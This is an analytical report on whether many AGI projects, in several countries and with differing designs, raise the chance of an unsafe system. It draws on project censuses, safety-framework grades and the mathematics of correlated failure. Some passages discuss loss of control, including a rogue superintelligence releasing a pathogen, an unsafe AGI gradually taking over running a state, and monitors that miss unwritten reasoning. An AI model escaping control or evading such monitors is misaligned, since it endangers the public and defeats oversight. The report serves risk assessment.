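# Does AI development in many countries, on differing designs, make an unsafe system more likely?

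## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Companies, state-backed laboratories and research groups in many countries are trying to build it. Each decides for itself how to train its systems, how they should behave, how hard to test them and when to release them. In this report, a project is any organisation, or unit within one, that makes these decisions for itself. Some writers on AI risk think that having many projects, under different governments and with very different ideas about safety, makes it more likely that one of them will build a system that does grave harm. Others answer that many attempts also give many chances of getting safety right.

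Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give a current version of the worry. Their main subject is competition between the United States and China, which they fear could end in defeat for the country that started it, in war, or in people losing control of AI far cleverer than themselves. In discussing loss of control, they cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them led by people who dismissed safety concerns. They expect some of these people to gamble because the prize is so large. Since it is faster and easier to build AGI without regard for safety, the gamblers may succeed first. Meanwhile, the fear of losing pushes more responsible developers to cut corners. The argument does not depend on the number 72, which should not be given much weight, because the survey is six years old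 and a group can run an AGI research programme without having anywhere near the money and computing power to finish it.

### Terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), a scientific assessment with contributors from more than 30 countries, calls an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through malfunction or malicious misuse. An unsafe system here means one that can cause grave harm in one of three ways. It may act against its developers' intentions. The extreme case is loss of control, in which the system operates outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. It may fail, as when software that helps run a power grid misreads its sensors. Or it may lack protection against misuse and, for example, give real help to someone planning a biological attack.

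The claim needs a threshold for how grave the harm from an unsafe system must be. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reserves the word "catastrophic" for events that kill at least 100 million people or are morally comparable. The argument can work with a lower threshold, but a very low one would make it uninteresting, because nearly every developer has released something that harmed somebody.

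The definition also applies to one system at a time, which leaves out some real dangers. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco when rival booking systems make phantom reservations, the restaurants' own systems overbook in response, and hundreds of people cannot get a table while tables stand empty. Every system in the example does its job, so many AI systems could together cause a good deal of this kind of harm even if none of them were unsafe under the definition.

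Alignment is a narrower idea than safety. As a first approximation, *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defines an aligned AI system as one that tries to do what its designers or users want. Alignment therefore guards against loss of control but not against misuse, since an aligned system will also serve people with harmful aims. This matters a great deal among rival states, because a system can follow one government's wishes perfectly and still endanger neighbouring countries. However, the claim about unsafe systems does not cover a system that a government builds as a weapon and that works as intended.

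A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing a model for grave dangers and for how the developer must respond to any it finds. The rules usually take an if-then form. For instance, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer holds it back until stronger safeguards are in place. Twelve companies published frameworks in 2025, according to *Second key update* from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and outsiders have trouble checking whether the companies follow them. A developer without a framework may still have heard of the dangers. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB-53 and China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 all address loss of control, according to *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026).

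A project's design philosophy is its set of basic choices about architecture and training, model behaviour, release and safety testing. The choice about release, for example, affects whether a developer can fix weaknesses found later. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can patch or withdraw it. If the developer publishes the trained parameters, the model becomes open-weight, and anyone can download, run and alter it. Bengio points out in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that the developer cannot repair those copies when someone discovers a new weakness.

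A development race is a contest in which arriving first brings an advantage and caution slows an actor down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define an actor as racing when it makes its decisions mainly to reach AGI before the others, so having competitors is not enough to make a race.

### Four routes to an unsafe system

The strongest version of the argument is that building AGI safely takes knowledge, time and self-restraint, and AI projects differ greatly in how much of each they have. Some developers have never read a safety framework, or think the subject is nonsense. Each government can regulate only the developers on its own soil. An unsafe system built in one country would also endanger the others, because a rogue superintelligence, in Bengio's words, "would not respect any border". The world is then only as safe as its worst project, and every additional project, government and engineering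 tradition makes it more likely that the worst one is very unsafe.

That paragraph contains four separate mechanisms, any of which could be real while the others are not.

One reason is the number of attempts. Even if every project were equally competent and careful, more projects would mean more occasions for something to go wrong, just as a city with two hundred restaurant kitchens will see more food poisoning than a town with twenty equally careful ones. There are also more attempts than projects, because each new model is another chance to get safety wrong. The 2025 essay *AI Safety in the Presence of Multiple ASI Systems* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability) argues that solving safety once is not enough.

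Another part of the argument concerns the least cautious developer. Suppose ten neighbours on a shared, dry hillside all have garden waste to burn, and each looks at the trees to judge whether the wind has dropped. Nine decide to wait, but the tenth thinks it is calm enough and lights a fire, which puts the whole hillside at risk. The tenth need not be more selfish than the rest, only more mistaken. Philosophers call this pattern the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the one who most underestimates its harm tends to decide for all. Ignorance has the same effect, because a neighbour who does not know that wind spreads fire will not look at the trees at all.

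Rivalry works differently because it changes how everyone behaves. Two pizza shops on the same street promise delivery within half an hour. Both owners would prefer their riders to stop at red lights, but once one shop begins to lose orders, its riders start running the lights, and soon the other shop's riders do too. In the AI case, Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time and fewer resources for alignment work, and to make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. They also expect it to encourage secrecy, which would hinder public debate about the risks. The argument depends on racers trading safety for speed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum openly assume that they do, relying on earlier authors, many of them theorists.

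The last mechanism is difference in design, because safety checks made for one design can miss dangers in another. A garage used to inspecting petrol cars may pass an electric car with a dangerous battery because its checklist doesn't cover batteries. Similarly, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is no use with a model that reasons without writing anything down, and a plan that depends on switching off access doesn't work for an open-weight model that thousands of people have already copied. Rendall and colleagues hardly discuss design, so this part of the argument needs support from other sources.

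The mechanisms can reinforce one another, as rivalry and lack of expertise do in a scenario from *AI Safety in the Presence of Multiple ASI Systems*. In it, the United States and China both build safe AGI, and Russia panics and rushes to catch up using stolen technology and black-market chips. Its scientists lack the others' expertise, so they build an unsafe system that looks safe to them and gradually let it run the state. The scenario is not evidence of how likely this is, but it shows why people who hold the argument seldom treat its parts separately.

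### Projects, countries and differences

The argument also tends to conflate three quantities that can vary separately: the number of projects, the number of countries they are in, and how much they differ. Ten companies in San Francisco that hire one another's engineers and read the same papers are ten projects in one country that differ rather little. Two national laboratories that start from the same open-weight model are in two countries but may barely differ. Two companies in the same country can also differ more from each other in their views on safety than either does from a foreign rival.

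Each additional project adds another chance of failure, whichever country it is in. As projects multiply, the least cautious developer also matters more, but only if developers differ in how cautious they are. Similarly, design matters only if the projects use different designs.

Dividing AI development among countries seems to matter most because of rivalry. A government can potentially act as a referee between two companies under it, but nobody has that role between two governments. States may also fear defeat more than companies do. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind an enemy, much as the slogan "Better dead than Red" once made nuclear war sound like the lesser evil. If that is right, two projects in hostile countries could be more dangerous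 than ten in one country.

### One unsafe system among many safe ones

All four mechanisms lead only to the existence of an unsafe system. For that to be a disaster, the safe systems around it must also fail to contain it, a premise that often goes unstated. *AI Safety in the Presence of Multiple ASI Systems* asks what happens if nine laboratories build safe AGI and a tenth builds unsafe AGI. Bengio doubts that the nine would beat the one, because the outcome depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage. He argues that a rogue AI could choose a weapon that favours attack. It might, for example, develop a pathogen in secret and release it all at once, while the defenders still had to find a cure. He concludes that nobody has good reason to be sure the defenders would win, though he does not claim that they would certainly lose.

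Others find it reassuring that there are several independent projects, because one may get safety right where the others fail, and its method can then spread. A single project that got safety wrong would leave nothing to fall back on. Rendall and colleagues agree that a method could spread. No state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so a state that learns how to align one has reason to share the method, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about locks against the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests that competition may also push developers to scrutinise one another and publish safety work. An older argument for having several projects concerns power more than safety. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, hoped for several AGIs so that nobody would become too powerful, according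 to the *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*.

Both sides assume that the attempts are independent. The forum post *Sufficiently many Godzillas as an alignment strategy* illustrates the problem with this assumption. Suppose an AGI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. This could mean that if developers build ten, about one will be aligned. It could also mean that there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten are aligned and a 90 per cent chance that none is. In the second case, building ten instead of one changes neither the chance of getting an unsafe system nor the chance of getting an aligned one. Failures are correlated when separately built systems tend to be unsafe together because they share methods, data or assumptions. The more correlated the failures are, the less the number of projects matters to either side's argument.

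### What would count as evidence

Whether more projects mean more danger depends on how independently they fail, which a count of projects cannot show by itself. Each project adds a separate chance of an unsafe system if grave faults appear in different models at different times and for unrelated reasons. But if the same trick defeats every developer's safeguards in the same week, ten projects carry little more risk than one. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, raise the same issue about alignment techniques, where the protection from using several together depends on how much their failures overlap.

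The argument about the least cautious developer requires that projects disagree about the danger, that the unworried ones can build an advanced system, and that nobody can stop them. Surveys of attitudes can test only the first of these conditions. If every project that dismisses safety lacks chips and money, their opinions are harmless for now, though Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. Good evidence against the argument would be an effective control, such as a chip supplier or regulator that has turned a reckless developer away.

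Carelessness in a company that has competitors is weak evidence that rivalry makes AI less safe, because the company might be just as careless without them. It would be stronger evidence if developers shortened their tests, weakened their published rules or brought releases forward as a rival drew near, especially if they did so more when they had more rivals. Safety work that held steady or grew under competition would count against the claim, as would the absence of a race. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, although they worry that American talk of a race could start one.

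Difference in design is the easiest of the four to test directly, because researchers can try a safety method developed for one kind of model on another. If the method works after minor adjustment, unfamiliar designs are not much of a problem. If it fails without anyone noticing, they are a serious one. Finding that one country's models behave worse than another's would not show that design is the cause, because a developer can also get bad results from a familiar design by skipping the safety training.

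## How many projects are there, where are they, and which have a safety framework?

The figure of 72 projects in 37 countries comes from the second of two surveys by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research organisation that studies threats to humanity as a whole. The first, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), searched for every active AGI project and found 45. The second, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), found 72.

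Nearly all of that apparent growth came from better searching. The second team looked in places that Baum had not, including Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code. They worked out that 70 projects had already existed in 2017, so the first census had missed more than a third of them, and the number hardly changed over the next three years.

### What the censuses counted

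To build the 2020 list, Fitzgerald and colleagues started from the earlier list, read the proceedings of the AGI conference and the field's journal, searched the web by keyword and followed up readers' suggestions. They counted a project as active if there was any public sign of work on it from 2018 to 2020, even if it had since closed. They left out groups that worked only on deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots, unless those groups said they were trying to build AGI. They read what each project had published and sorted the projects by type of institution, openness of code, military links, country, goals, attention to safety and size.

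The list includes OpenAI and DeepMind, but also Uber's AI laboratory, two Swiss-based projects to simulate the brain and many tiny companies. Of the 72 projects, 53 fell into the two smallest size classes, roughly 15 full-time staff or fewer, and only four were large. The list predates Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek.

Projects had their headquarters in only 23 of the 37 countries, while the other 14 hosted a partner institution or a branch office. One European consortium, the Human Brain Project, alone worked in 19 countries. The United States led 32 projects, China five, the United Kingdom four and Russia three, and most of the remaining projects were in countries allied with the United States. China led or took part in nine projects, six of which also involved the United States, and Fitzgerald and colleagues read this as a sign of cooperation more than rivalry. They found no public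 evidence that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, though they noted that such a programme might well be secret.

The team put each project into one of four groups according to its approach to safety. Eighteen (25 per cent) were active, meaning they had people or work dedicated to making AGI safe. Twelve (17 per cent) acknowledged the problem but did no dedicated work on it. Four (6 per cent) argued that the concerns were mistaken, and these are the dismissive projects that worry Rendall and colleagues. For the other 38 (53 per cent), the team found too little information to judge. The coding rules lowered the number of dismissive projects, because a project that did some safety work counted as active even if it called other people's fears misguided.

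Three clusters stood out. The first was companies that said they wanted to benefit humanity and worked on safety. The second was university groups that wanted to advance knowledge and did little or no safety work, some of them with American military research funding. The third was many private companies, mostly small, with various goals and no visible safety work. If these clusters are a guide, a project's size and type of institution indicated its attitude to safety at least as well as its country did.

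Fitzgerald and colleagues call their total a lower bound. They relied on public documents, searched mainly in English and estimated that about six active projects had not yet become visible. The same limits affect the safety figures. A five-person company with a two-page website may not mention safety because it publishes very little, and a team could do safety work without announcing it. Fitzgerald and colleagues accept this but still think the data strongly suggest widespread neglect. For the 38 silent projects, it seems safer to draw the weaker conclusion that in 2020 people could set out to build AGI without feeling any need to mention the danger in public, whether or not they had heard of it.

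### Who can build a frontier model in 2026

More recent lists concentrate on developers that can build, or come close to building, a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, ranks companies' safety practices twice a year. Its latest *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, of which five are American, three Chinese and one French. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, examined nine leading Chinese developers, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Three companies are on both lists, so together they name 15 developers. Adding every company that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework brings the total to 27, in six countries.

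| Country or region | Developers | Position |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (based in London), Meta, xAI; also Amazon, IBM, Inflection, Magic, Microsoft, Nvidia | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the most capable public models |
| China | Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent, Z.ai; also 01.AI | Less than a year behind in some cases |
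| Europe | Mistral (France) | The leading European developer, some way behind the leaders |
| The Gulf | G42, Technology Innovation Institute (both United Arab Emirates) | Seoul signatories, outside the index |
| South Korea | NAVER, Samsung | Seoul signatories, outside the index |
| Canada | Cohere | Seoul signatory, outside the index |
| Japan, India | None on these lists | Led one and two projects respectively in the 2020 census |

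Whether a developer appears in the index does not prove that it is strong or weak. The Future of Life Institute chose companies partly by their place on a public leaderboard in April 2026 and partly by their investment in new systems. ByteDance and Moonshot were not selected either. The institute also reserves at least one place each for North America, Europe and Asia, and it kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time. DeepSeek released its V4 model after the selection.

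The biggest change since 2020 is in China. In 2020 it led five of 72 projects, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's 2017 census, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, had described all the Chinese projects it found as small. *Red Lines* (2026), an assessment of the risks that Chinese AI poses to American security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems for coding, reasoning and carrying out tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the gap between Chinese open-weight models and the leading closed models at under a year in some cases, according to China Daily. Both censuses expressed the hope that the concentration of projects in the United States and its allies would make common rules easier to agree. That hope looks weaker today, because rules that bind only those countries would miss many of the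 strongest developers.

Still, 15 or even 27 is far fewer than 72, and the census had left out most deep-learning groups. The number is smaller mainly because most groups that set out to build AGI cannot pay for the chips, electricity and engineers that a frontier model requires. Governments also restrict the supply of chips. In May 2026, the American government approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip by about ten Chinese companies, according to an analysis from Fudan University. These included Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but also distributors and server businesses such as Lenovo and Foxconn, so even fewer AI developers were approved. Such controls do not fully determine who can compete. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), a set of observations from China's main AI conference, reports that shortages of computing power are real but that Chinese developers are getting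 better at working around them.

The cost of training also offers less protection than it might seem to, because a group that cannot train a frontier model may be able to download one that is only months behind. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that the safety filters DeepSeek runs on its own servers do not come with the downloaded model. This kind of danger depends on how many people have a copy, which nobody can count.

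By contrast, a developer that trains its own models but trails the leaders by nine months will reach a dangerous ability nine months after they do, unless progress stops or someone prevents it. Its safety rules therefore matter even while it is behind. The delay lets it learn from the leaders' accidents and copy their safeguards, if they publish them.

### Promises and published frameworks

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published its first framework that September. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, developers from several countries promised to publish their own.

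Twelve signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments had published a safety framework by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nine were American: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia and Magic. The others were NAVER in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada. Six signatories had not published one: Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, and the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices such as phones.

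Developers can also commit themselves by signing the European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025. The code is a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter applies only to the makers of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. No Chinese developer is on the list, and Meta declined to sign, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act if they offer their models in Europe.

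Seventeen Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments through an industry body, the AI Industry Alliance of China, according to China Daily. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of commitments, and that none of the Chinese signatories had kept the promise they made in Seoul. That article dates from October 2025, and much has happened since.

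By then, one Chinese project, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, had already published a full framework. It wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, and set out in detail how a developer should monitor and manage the risks of frontier models. A second version has since been published. In September 2026, the standards committee TC260, guided by China's internet regulator, also issued *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Its preface warns that AI is starting to improve itself and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of progress will outrun their ability to foresee and control it. Like version 2.0, it covers loss of control, but it is guidance from a government body rather than a company's promise about its own models.

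DeepSeek published a policy of its own on 3 December 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the published 12-page summary covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and refers to the red lines in the framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. DeepSeek will decide separately whether to offer a model on its own servers and whether to release the model's weights. It will test any model it plans to release, and those tests will leave out the filters that protect the online version.

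DeepSeek sets the conditions for releasing a new model by comparing it with existing ones, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). A model that is less capable in a dangerous area than the strongest open-weight model goes into tier L1, and DeepSeek may release it once it passes the relevant safety assessment. A model that equals or beats the strongest open-weight model goes into L2 and needs further analysis, extra safeguards and the approval of a new ethics committee. A model that matches the best closed models goes into L3, and DeepSeek will release its weights only if an assessment shows a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the company's red lines.

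This is a real framework with an if-then structure, but the boundaries between its tiers depend on what rivals have done. If another developer published the weights of a model that is very good at finding security holes, a DeepSeek model that is nearly as good would drop from L2 to L1 and no longer need the committee's approval, although it would be as dangerous as before. This is partly reasonable, because another model with a widely available ability may add little harm, but it means the least cautious open-weight developer can lower the level of scrutiny at DeepSeek. Liu also doubts whether companies will keep their own rules when safety and profit conflict.

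American frameworks are open to the same doubt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve published documents on 65 criteria, and the best, Anthropic's, earned about a third of the available marks. Frameworks also change. METR's *Published company policies* shows five versions of Anthropic's in 2026 alone. Frequent revision can be a good sign in a young field, but the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a red line. Some had made the promise depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had created a durable replacement.

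### Differences within countries and between them

Countries are easiest to compare in the July 2026 index, because the same seven experts graded every company. They reviewed evidence on 37 indicators, including testing for dangerous abilities and protection for whistleblowers. Their grades were averaged into a score on the American scale, where 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F.

| Developer | Country | Seoul promise | EU code | Own published framework | Grade for framework, July 2026 | Overall score |
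|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Yes | Yes | Yes | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | US | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | Yes | Yes | Yes | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | US | Yes | No | Yes | C- | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | Yes | No | None as of July 2026 | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | China | No | No | None as of July 2026 | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | US | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | D | 0.65 |
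| DeepSeek | China | No | No | Since December 2026 | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | Yes | Yes | No full framework as of July 2026 | F | 0.33 |

A developer's country clearly affects whether it has published a safety framework. In July, all five American companies had one and none of the three Chinese companies did. Law is probably part of the reason. The Future of Life Institute notes that American developers published fuller frameworks as deadlines under American and European rules approached, whereas Z.ai and Alibaba leave much of the subject to the Chinese state. Chinese companies may see little point in publishing their own rules when a regulator sets them.

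The average overall score is about 1.8 for the American companies and about 0.7 for the Chinese ones, a gap of one grade. But Anthropic and xAI, both American, are two grades apart, and xAI scored below two of the three Chinese companies. Without the top three, the American average falls to about 1.0, close to the scores of Z.ai and Alibaba. So most of the national gap comes from three American companies that scored well above all the others. The lowest-scoring company is in Europe, which has the strictest law. The Future of Life Institute calls inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one", and its grades support that, though nine companies are too few to say much about whole countries.

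The scores partly measure openness, because the reviewers had to rely mostly on public documents. They could not check what companies told them, and only five of the nine (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) answered the institute's questionnaire. A company that tests carefully but discloses nothing will look much like one that does not test. The institute briefed its reviewers on Chinese regulation to reduce this problem, but the briefing could not reveal unpublished tests.

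The same difficulty affects SemiAnalysis's figure for China. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of the 857 models that the nine Chinese developers had released since 2021, or 3.6 per cent. Only nine models had results available by launch day. China Economic Review adds that the companies may have tested in private. The total must also include many minor models, since it averages about 95 per company, and there is no matching count for American or European developers. The index suggests that the leading American companies do disclose more. Anthropic received a B+ for sharing information and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, while the three Chinese companies, xAI and Mistral each received a D or D-.

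Reviewers graded nine developers on their planning for AI that could escape human control or threaten humanity's survival. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. The reviewers therefore considered even the best developers badly prepared for the gravest danger.

### Developers that do not know and developers that decline

All the companies in the index have heard of safety frameworks, though some versions of the argument about many projects depend on developers that have not. Z.ai and Mistral signed a public promise in Seoul to write one, and DeepSeek has now written one. Alibaba did not sign, but it has published a report on how it aligns its models, attacks them to find weaknesses and screens their content, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. Whether a company has a framework is not a reliable guide to how much safety work it does.

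Companies without a safety framework lack one for different reasons. The Future of Life Institute judges that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the most serious risks and sometimes dismiss them, even though the company has signed both the Seoul commitments and the European code. Z.ai and Alibaba seem to wait for the government to tell them what to do, an approach described in one comment in the index as "complete passivity". Meta rejected the European code but kept its own rules. xAI has published a framework, but the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking failed tests to release decisions.

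These differences affect what might change a developer's behaviour. More information would do little to change Mistral's, because it already has plenty. A company that follows its regulator could change quickly if the regulator did, and there are some signs of change in China. In the autumn of 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported on a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and limits on the use of Moonshot's Kimi for cyberattacks. DeepSeek published a policy five months after receiving an F for its framework, but the reviewers have not yet graded the policy.

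Small projects are more likely to be truly unaware of safety issues. In the 2020 census, only five of the 13 purely academic projects had publicly acknowledged AGI safety issues or worked on them, and most small companies had said nothing about them. Some of these groups have surely read the frameworks by now, and few could train a frontier model. But a team that downloads a strong model and alters it does not have to sign a code, publish a policy or answer a questionnaire, so it will not appear in any of these counts.

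## Does each additional project raise the chance that one of them is unsafe?

About fifteen developers can build a frontier model or something close to one. The total risk depends on how likely each of them is to build an unsafe system and on whether they tend to fail together. Nobody knows either with any precision, but working through invented numbers is still useful because it shows which disagreements arithmetic can settle.

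### Independent projects

It is easiest to start with the chance that nothing goes wrong. Suppose a project has a 5 per cent chance of building an unsafe system over the next ten years, and so a 95 per cent chance of not building one. If a second project runs the same risk, and its fate has nothing to do with the first one's, the chance that both stay safe is 95 per cent of 95 per cent, or about 90 per cent. Each further project multiplies the figure by 0.95 again. What remains is the chance that at least one of them builds an unsafe system. In general, if project i is unsafe with probability pᵢ and the n projects are independent:

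P(at least one unsafe) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each project has a 5 per cent risk of being unsafe, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 5 per cent with one project, 23 per cent with five and 40 per cent with ten. Each additional project raises the chance unless its own risk is zero. The increases get smaller, from 4.75 percentage points for the second project to about 3.2 for the tenth, because a new project changes the outcome only if all the others are safe. The formula assumes that a new project doesn't change the others' risk, but a real one might make its rivals rush or give them a better safety method.

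A very large number of projects would be dangerous even if each carried only a tiny risk. If a thousand groups each ran a risk of one in a thousand, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one unsafe system. Asya Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, describes a future in which many people can build dangerous AGI before anyone can build a safe one. Large organisations make most advances in machine learning, but smaller teams soon reproduce them with far less money, and Bergal doubts that the large organisations could protect their software from determined thieves.

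### Unequal care

The July 2026 grades for developers' safety frameworks ranged from B- to F, so it is unrealistic to assume that every project is equally risky. Suppose instead that nine projects each have a 1 per cent chance of building an unsafe system and a tenth has a 30 per cent chance. The chance of at least one unsafe system is then 36 per cent. Closing one of the careful projects would lower it by less than one percentage point, while closing the careless one would lower it to about 9 per cent. The number of projects is therefore a poor guide to the risk without some idea of how careful each one is.

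The average risk in this example is 3.9 per cent. Ten projects that each ran that risk would have a 33 per cent chance of producing at least one unsafe system, so the uneven group is more dangerous than an even one with the same average. To see why, consider just two projects. If each has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 19 per cent. If one has a 20 per cent chance and the other cannot fail, it is 20 per cent. The difference is the 1 per cent chance that both of the equal projects fail, which counts only once towards the chance of at least one failure. More generally, if two projects' risks lie a distance d on either side of their average a, the chance that both stay safe is (1 − a − d)(1 − a + d) = (1 − a)² − d², which falls as the spread widens.

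The effect is modest, though. With ten projects and an average risk of 3.9 per cent, the chance that at least one is unsafe is at most 39 per cent, reached when a single project carries all the risk. A reckless developer increases that chance mainly by raising the average.

### Projects that fail together

All these figures change if the projects' outcomes are linked. The table shows five projects that each have a 5 per cent chance of being unsafe. In the middle row, there is a 50 per cent chance that all five have the same outcome, safe or unsafe, and otherwise their outcomes are independent.

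| Link between the five projects | At least one unsafe | All five unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 23% | 1 in 3.2 million |
| Even chance of a shared fate | 14% | 1 in 40 |
| Always fail together | 5% | 1 in 20 |

Different designs push projects towards the top row, making at least one failure more likely but failure of all five far less likely. If one unsafe system is enough to cause a catastrophe, variety is harmful. But if safe systems can contain an unsafe one, the right-hand column is what matters, and variety seems to offer strong protection.

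Anyone relying on that protection needs the projects to be almost perfectly independent, whereas each added project raises the chance of at least one unsafe system even if the projects are only roughly independent. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the five projects are bound to turn out alike, either all safe or all unsafe. The chance of at least one unsafe system barely changes from 23 per cent, but the chance that all five are unsafe rises from one in 3.2 million to about one in 2,000.

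Projects' failures can be correlated even if the projects share no code or staff. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that AGI is easy to align, in which case no project builds an unsafe system, and a 10 per cent chance that it is hard, in which case each project has a 50 per cent chance of building one. Each project's overall risk is then 5 per cent. The chance that at least one of five projects builds an unsafe system is about 10 per cent, which is lower than if their failures were independent, because they can fail only if alignment is hard.

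### Evidence from programs and language models

Software engineers have tested a similar assumption. In multi-version programming, separate teams write the same program, a computer runs all the versions, and a majority vote decides the output. The method depends on the same mistake rarely appearing in several versions. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students did not discuss the program with one another.

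Each of the 27 programs passed 200 trial cases before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six never failed, and the others each got more than 99 per cent of the cases right. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. To check whether three points lay on a straight line, some students tested for only one of the two angles that would show it. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working independently make mistakes in the same places. They also warn that their result may not extend to other programs.

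In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI models in place of students. Models from several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, wrote the 48 accepted programs in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with an expected 115. A common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Of the 158 pairs in which the programs came from different coding tools and each failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

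Variety did help in this experiment. None of the programs from OpenAI's coding tool failed, and a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But much of that gain came from outvoting a few very bad programs, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times. Voting is also less useful against an unsafe AGI, because a majority vote can't overrule a system that somebody has already released.

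Language models make similar mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. Having the same developer raised agreement by only about two percentage points on that leaderboard and seven on the larger one, so using models from different developers added little variety. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even across companies and architectures. The projects closest to AGI will probably have the most accurate models, so their errors are less likely to be independent.

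The formula requires knowing how often models are wrong at the same time, which is not quite the same as how often they choose the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) measures simultaneous errors more directly. It tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If each model had independently missed half of the questions, the expected number would have been practically zero.

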